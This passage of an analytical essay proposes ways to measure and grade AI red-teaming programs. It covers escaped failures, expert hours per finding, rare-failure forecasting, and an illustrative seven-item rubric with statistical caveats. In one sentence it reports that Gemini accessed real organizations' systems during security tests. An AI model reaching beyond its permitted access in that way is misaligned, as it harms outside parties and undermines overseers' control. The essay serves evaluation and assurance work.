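The two red teams missed exactly the same flaws, but the smaller company has fewer escaped failures in total and a higher rate of them, at 13 per million conversations compared with the larger company's two. The rate looks better for the larger company because users can discover each flaw only once, so new discoveries become rarer as usage grows. Comparing the first million conversations of each product would be fairer.

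Outside scrutiny is harder to adjust for. A product that nobody examines will seem to have few flaws. An assessor could pay the same outside testers to spend equal time on both chatbots, but that would measure what those testers can find, and they have blind spots like any other team.

Failures also have to become known. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a January incident involving an early prototype of Claude Opus 4.6, the fourth such incident, according to *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026). The company found it only after examining sessions that its first internal review had left out. Also in September, news organizations reported that Google's Gemini had accessed the systems of three real organizations during security tests in May.

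These incidents involved a prototype and a test, so they aren't strictly escaped failures. But they show that a count of escaped failures can be wrong for months even when a company is looking for them. If a grade depended on the count, companies would also have a reason to call a failure minor. An assessor would need access to internal incident records and a way to check that they were complete.

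Serious failures are also rare enough for luck to matter. Suppose one program lets two escape in an average year and another lets four escape. If the failures occur at random, the worse program will do at least as well as the better one in about 27% of years. Several years of data would help, but the retailer replaces its model every four months, and its red team may change in that time too.

### Expert hours per serious finding

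Without waiting for failures after release, a company can divide the hours skilled testers spend by the number of serious failures they find. Attackers have limited time too, so the result is a rough guide to how hard the product is to attack. If the retailer's team needed 10 hours per serious failure in March and 80 in June, the chatbot has probably become harder to exploit.

The findings have to be real and distinct. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a similar measure, the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities found per unit of time. Validation can greatly change the result. In one case described in *Agentic Security* (2026), an automated tool reported many successful attacks, but most were refusals that repeated the harmful phrase.

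*Agentic Security* estimates that the simple checkers supplied with most such tools flag about 90% of real successes, but also 30% of harmless replies. Suppose a team makes 1,000 attempts in 100 hours, and 50 succeed. The checker flags 45 of these, along with 285 harmless replies. The team appears to have a finding every 18 minutes, but it actually has one about every two hours, even before anyone removes duplicates.

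A high number of hours per finding can mean a strong product or a weak team. The retailer's figure might rise from 10 hours to 80 because its best tester left. An assessor could check by having the team test an older version of the chatbot alongside the new one. If the team now needs 80 hours per finding on the old version too, the testers have probably become less effective.

When a team finds nothing, the measure gives only a limit, as with a clean set of trial conversations. If serious findings occur at random, on average once every 67 hours, there is still a 5% chance that a team will find none in 200 hours, or five weeks of one person's work. A clean report after that much work is therefore weak evidence that the system would withstand an attacker who spends two weeks on it.

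Automation makes hours harder to compare, because a company can replace a tester's time with computing power. Anthropic notes that its red teaming agent produces many concerning-looking conversations that a person still has to review. A fair comparison would count the hours spent on review and the cost of running the agent.

### Forecasting rare failures

A red team could also predict what will go wrong after release, and an assessor could check those specific predictions. But a test that finds no failures doesn't rule out rare ones. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a test can't even distinguish a one-in-ten-billion failure from one that is ten billion times rarer.

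In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test by estimating the probability that a prompt will cause a failure, instead of recording only whether it did. A prompt that has never caused a failure might still do so once in 10,000 tries. They found that the highest probability among the prompts tends to rise predictably as the number of prompts grows, so they could extend the trend to more prompts than they had tested.

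Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts causes a failure once in a million tries (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and under the relationship that Jones and colleagues use, it shrinks by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should therefore cause a failure about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. The team can make this forecast after testing only 1,000 prompts, even if none of them caused a failure.

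In the main tests of dangerous information, Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the probability that the riskiest of up to 90,000 prompts would elicit it. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This is accurate enough to tell a remote risk from a substantial one, but not to make much finer distinctions. If the forecast is one in 1,000, the true probability could easily be one in 200 or one in 5,000. The method underestimated the probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they may lead a company to release a model that it should hold back.

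The forecasts, like the 95% bound for a clean test, apply only to prompts similar to those in the test. Jones and colleagues drew their test prompts and later prompts from the same source, and didn't study attackers who adapt to the model. They also extended the trend by at most a factor of 1,000, while forecasts for a popular product might have to extend it much further.

A forecast lets an assessor judge the team separately from the product. If the retailer's team predicted five improper refunds in the first million conversations and there were 50, the team badly underestimated the risk. If it predicted 50 and management released the chatbot anyway, the team did its job. The retailer can estimate the true number by checking a random sample of its refunds instead of waiting for outsiders to report improper ones.

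## A rubric for red teaming programs and how to test it

Each of these measures covers only part of a red team's work. A team could find most planted flaws at a company that never fixes the real ones, so a grade for the whole program has to combine several measures.

### Published proposals

In their list of questions, Feffer and colleagues ask a team to state before testing begins how much risk is acceptable and what would count as success. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* scores automated tools on how many findings they produce per unit of time, how severe the findings are, how many of six threat categories they cover, how many prove false when experts check a sample, how often testers can reproduce them, and how much they differ from known attacks.

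OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* (2026) is a guide for companies hiring an outside red team. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the guide's good signs include novel findings, reproducible tests, and human checks of severe findings. Its bad signs include a stock list of known attacks presented as the vendor's own work, promises of complete coverage, and unexplained scores.

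Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose regular outside audits of the leading AI companies' safety and security practices. They expect overly rigid standards to turn into box-ticking and overly loose ones to let companies shop for a lenient auditor.

We know of no study that compares scores under any of these proposals with later failures. The proposals also include little guidance on how to combine their parts. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) has a rubric for judging test scenarios before anyone runs them, but leaves open whether the rubric's categories should count equally.

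### Seven things to score

The rubric in the table is our illustration. It draws on these proposals, but it isn't a published standard and nobody has tested it. Each item gets a score from 1 to 5, and a written policy with no record of use gets a 1.

| Item | Evidence required | How a company could game it | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of planted flaws | Share of at least 20 planted flaws that the team finds, plus its false alarms | Choose easy flaws, warn the team, or flag everything | An outsider chooses the flaws and includes some versions without any |
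| Escaped failures | Serious failures that outsiders found in the past year, with usage figures | Call serious failures minor | The assessor applies a fixed definition to a random sample of incident records |
| Time from finding to verified fix | Dates of each serious finding, its fix and the retests | Start the clock late, or retest once | The clock starts with the tester's first note; open cases count |
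| Retests after model changes | Release records matched with test records | Call a change minor, or rerun old tests | The assessor picks the changes; some attacks must be new |
| Coverage of a stated threat model | A threat model dated before testing, with results for each threat | Leave out difficult threats | An outside expert adds threats; the report lists untested ones |
| Independence of testers | Contracts, payments and reporting lines | Hire a friendly firm | Standard contracts and public disclosure of financial ties |
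| Power to delay release | What happened after each serious objection | Stage a harmless delay, or discourage objections | The assessor interviews randomly chosen testers in private |

The rubric must count open cases because an average time to fix can hide them. Suppose the retailer's team reports ten serious flaws, and engineers fix five in four days each but never fix the others. The average time to fix is four days. The share of serious flaws with a verified fix within 30 days is 50%, which describes the results much better. Majumdar and colleagues point out that a company doesn't have to address every risk its red team identifies. A manager could therefore sign a dated decision to accept a risk, but the rubric should count such decisions separately from fixes.

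Retests matter most after large changes. Srivastava and colleagues argue that red teaming has to be repeated in cycles, especially when the application's structure changes. For the retailer, that would include connecting the chatbot to a new payment system, even if the AI model stays the same. The tested version also has to match the one customers get. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks before release, says it tests versions as close as possible to the final configuration, including the tools the model can use.

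Coverage is easy to inflate because the company writes the list of threats. If the retailer lists five ways to steal refunds with typed messages and tests them all, it has 100% coverage. If an outside expert adds five ways to steal them with doctored images, coverage drops to 50% even though the testing hasn't changed. Feffer and colleagues recommend that reports name the significant risks that testers knowingly left out, which would let a buyer see the gap.

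A more independent red team may have less power to stop a release. Feffer and colleagues note that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending that a release be blocked, while an outside team may recommend it but often can't enforce it. The best arrangement is probably a mixed team that reports to someone other than the head of the product. Brundage and colleagues recommend that whoever leads an audit own no shares directly in the company, and that people wait before moving between industry and auditing jobs. The same rules would suit outside red teamers.

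A written power to delay a release is weak evidence that the power will be used. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that, as of December 2025, 12 AI developers had published safety policies for their most advanced models. Nine of the policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, contained conditions for halting a deployment. Seven months later, a panel of experts said that these four companies had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near specified danger thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). An assessor should therefore look at what managers did when testers objected. If testers never objected, she has no evidence either way and should say so instead of awarding a middling score.

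### Two invented programs

Suppose program A has a detailed threat model, complete records and a retest schedule, and its process scores 4 out of 5. Program B keeps rough notes and decides in conversation what to test, so its process scores 2. An assessor plants 20 flaws of similar difficulty in each company's chatbot. A finds 6 and B finds 14.

A detection rate below 20% earns a 1, 20 to 39% a 2, 40 to 59% a 3, 60 to 79% a 4, and 80% or higher a 5. The table compares several ways of combining process and detection. In the row where detection is one of seven items, the other six each get the program's process score to keep the arithmetic simple.

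| | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Process score | 4 | 2 |
| Planted flaws found | 6 of 20 (30%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Detection score | 2 | 4 |
| Average, with detection as half | 3 | 3 |
| Average, with detection as one of seven items | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| First average, capped at the detection score | 2 | 3 |
| Second average, capped at the detection score | 2 | 2.3 |

If detection counts for half the grade, the programs tie, although B found more than twice as many flaws. If all seven items count equally, A comes out well ahead, and a buyer who trusted that average would choose the team that missed 14 of 20 flaws. The cap limits a program's overall grade to its detection score, so A drops to 2 and B comes out ahead with either average.

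The SANS Institute's self-assessment uses caps so that a strong area can't hide a weak one. A company's overall stage can be at most one above its lowest score in three areas, and at most one above its score for governance. The reasoning is sound, but a limit of one above the lowest score would leave both A and B at 3. SANS also tells companies to give themselves no more than a 2 for anything they can't support with a document, policy or metric, which would penalize B for its rough notes but not affect A.

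Capping also has drawbacks. If one test decides the grade, a company will prepare for that test, and its team may get better at finding planted flaws than real ones. Weaknesses other than poor detection should also limit a grade. If B's company ignored all 14 findings, a 3 would be far too generous, so we would add a second cap for verified fixes. But adding a cap for every item would make the overall grade equal to the lowest score, and A and B would tie again at 2.

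B's low process score might also mean that its success depends on one brilliant tester. But Brundage and colleagues, who favor standardized audits, still consider loosely structured red teaming essential for finding new kinds of failure. A second test a year later, with different flaws and perhaps different staff, would be a better guide to whether B's results last than the state of its notes.

### How little 20 flaws can separate

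A score based on 20 flaws depends heavily on luck. A's result of 30% has a 95% interval of about 15 to 52%, roughly the range of true detection rates that could plausibly have produced it. B's interval is about 48 to 85%. Scored on their true rates, A could therefore get a 1, 2 or 3, and B a 3, 4 or 5.

B is probably the better team, even though the intervals overlap slightly. If both teams had the same true rate, chance would produce a gap of eight or more flaws less than 2% of the time. The size of B's lead is much less certain, and could plausibly be from 9 to 62 percentage points.

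Most real comparisons would be closer than this one. If one team found 9 of 20 flaws and another found 12, they could easily be equally good, because two teams that each find half of all flaws on average would differ by at least three flaws about 43% of the time. An assessor would have to plant about 170 flaws for each team to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a team that finds 45% of flaws and one that finds 60%.

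Because of the cap, this uncertainty also affects the overall grade. A team whose true rate is 30% would get a detection score other than 2 about one time in three. With 100 flaws, the problem largely disappears. If A found 30 of 100, its interval would be 22 to 40%, and if B found 70, its interval would be 60 to 78%, so each interval would fall almost entirely within the range for one score. An assessor could encourage larger tests by basing the cap on the lower end of the interval. B's cap would then be 3 after finding 14 of 20 flaws, but 4 after finding 70 of 100.

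Planting more flaws doesn't fix an unfair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about attack success rates with a medical example. If researchers compare survival three years after one treatment with survival two years after another, no number of patients will show which treatment is better. Similarly, if A's assessor counts a flaw as found only when the team identifies its cause, while B's assessor accepts any report of odd behavior, the two detection rates measure different things, and the intervals around them don't account for the difference.

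Both teams also need similar conditions. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what outside evaluations should disclose, including the system tested, its access to tools, the testers' methods and resources, and how they checked the results. If B had 400 hours and the chatbot's full instructions, while A had 40 hours and only the customer's view, the gap between their results might reflect the time and access management gave them more than their skill.

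### Grade first, then count failures

The rubric is worth using to compare companies only if its grades predict later failures. To test this, researchers would first have two assessors grade each program separately. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and having a second auditor repeat some audits with equal access. If the two assessors often disagreed, the researchers would need to rewrite the rubric before testing whether its grades predict failures.

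The researchers would then register a forecast by depositing it with someone else before anyone knows the results. The forecast might be that each additional level goes with a quarter fewer escaped failures in a product's first million conversations. They would also have to register their definition of a serious failure and their method of analysis. Otherwise, they could try several definitions afterward and report the one under which the rubric worked. Brundage and colleagues recommend this kind of registration for audits for the same reason.

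Escaped failures are one item in the rubric, but they are also what the grade is supposed to predict. A product that failed often last year may fail often this year because it is fragile, however good its red team is. The researchers should therefore count only earlier failures toward the grade, and also check whether the other six items predict later failures on their own.

Over the next year, a panel that doesn't know the grades would decide which reported failures are serious and new. The researchers would then adjust for usage by comparing failures over the same number of conversations for each product. They would also need to adjust for how long outsiders spend searching. Suppose outsiders find four serious failures in one product after 200 hours and six in another after 600 hours. They found one failure every 50 hours in the first product, but only one every 100 hours in the second.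 Since nobody knows how long most outsiders search, the researchers would also need a count from paid testers who spend equal time on every product.

The researchers would also want to adjust for company size and for what each product can do, because a chatbot that issues refunds can fail in more ways than one that only answers questions. But adjusting for what a product can do gives a red team no credit for persuading its company to limit the product, so they should publish the results with and without that adjustment.

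The most useful result would be whether the grade predicts failures better than simpler information does. If company size predicts them just as well, buyers don't need the rubric. If the detection score alone predicts failures as well as all seven items together, assessors could drop the other six and spend the money on planting more flaws.

### Why 12 developers are too few

In a study of only the 12 developers in METR's list, the correlation between grades and failures would need an absolute value above about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 100 organizations, it would need to exceed only about 0.20.

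Suppose the true correlation is 0.3, which would be respectable given that many other things also influence failure. A study of 12 developers would have about a 15% chance of detecting it, while a study of 100 organizations would have about an 86% chance. So if the smaller study found no correlation, we would learn little about the rubric.

A positive result from the smaller study would also be misleading, because a correlation would have to be nearly twice the true one to reach significance. An observed correlation of 0.58 would have a 95% interval from just above 0 to 0.87, so the grade could be anything from nearly useless to excellent.

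Counting each model release separately would help less than it seems to. If each of the 12 developers made five releases, the researchers would have 60 results, but releases from the same company share a red team, managers and many customers. If the failure counts of two releases from the same company had a correlation of 0.5, the 60 results would contain about as much information as 20 independent ones.

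The other way to reach 100 is to include ordinary companies that build products on other firms' models, like the retailer. BSIMM's latest edition covers 111 organizations, so a study of this size is feasible. But the study would mostly show whether the rubric works for companies like the retailer, because developers of advanced models face different threats. We would still start with the larger group, because if the rubric couldn't predict failures among 100 ordinary companies, we would have little reason to expect it to work for 12 unusual ones.

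### Separate scores or a single level

A profile would report all seven scores, while a single level would combine them and could hide differences that matter to a buyer who cares mainly about testing. For example, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade of any AI company in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). But OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a range of outside testers.

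Anthropic's grades ranged from a D+ for existential safety to a B+ for information sharing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) explains that seven experts reviewed public materials and companies' survey answers, and their assessments were averaged to produce the final grades. It adds that a strong score for disclosure or governance doesn't show how well a model will resist attacks in a particular product.

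The Cloud Security Alliance also expects different parts of a company's security program to be at different levels, and says most organizations shouldn't aim for level 5 in most categories. This makes sense for red teaming too. The retailer needs quick fixes and frequent retests, but it may not need a specialist in biological weapons.

Profiles have drawbacks. A company can advertise its best score and leave out the rest. Comparing seven scores instead of one also makes a false difference more likely. If two programs were equally good on every item and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one apparent difference would be about 30%. And buyers with many suppliers will often want one number, so if assessors don't provide it, somebody else may average the scores badly.

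On balance we favor the profile, with the detection result given as a count, such as 14 of 20, and the date and product version included. If a buyer insists on a single level, the assessor should cap it based on the scores for detection and verified fixes, and publish all seven scores beside it.

A reader also needs to know how much the assessor relied on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rate the audit instead of the company. Auditors rely more on what the company tells them at the lower levels and can rule out serious deception at the highest, although the top two levels aren't yet feasible. With such a label, a buyer could tell whether a score of 4 was based on company documents or on the assessor's own tests.

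### Who should use the scores

A company could use this rubric now to improve its own red team. Program A's managers would learn that their search is weak despite their careful records, and could hire more inventive testers. If the low score was due to bad luck, they would have wasted some money. They could also change items to fit their business, which would spoil comparisons with other companies but do no harm internally. Testers have more reason to be candid when a bad score leads to help instead of a lost contract.

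Procurement is riskier because a mistake can exclude a good supplier or admit a bad one. Suppose a buyer requires every red team to find at least 10 of 20 planted flaws. A team with a true detection rate of 60% would fail about 13% of the time, and a team with a true rate of 40% would pass about 24% of the time. If the weaker team could take the test four times with different assessors and report only its best result, its chance of passing would rise to about 67%. To prevent this, buyers would need a public register that lists every test before it begins.

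For now, a buyer could ask for the profile without setting a pass mark. The profile would still be useful, because a supplier that can't produce a single verified retest probably has a problem, whatever its average score. Brundage and colleagues go further and recommend that governments require audits before buying AI services, with especially strong requirements in areas such as health and defense. Requiring an audit is easier to defend than requiring a particular grade, because the buyer gets evidence without relying on an untested threshold.

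Regulators would need even stronger evidence than customers would, because a company can turn down a customer but has to obey the law. They would also need someone to check the assessors. Brundage and colleagues suggest a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modeled on the US board that oversees auditors of public companies. Even a successful validation study wouldn't be enough, because the companies in it would have had little reason to game their grades. Once grades affected who could sell a product, researchers would have to repeat the study to find out whether higher-rated programs still let fewer failures escape.
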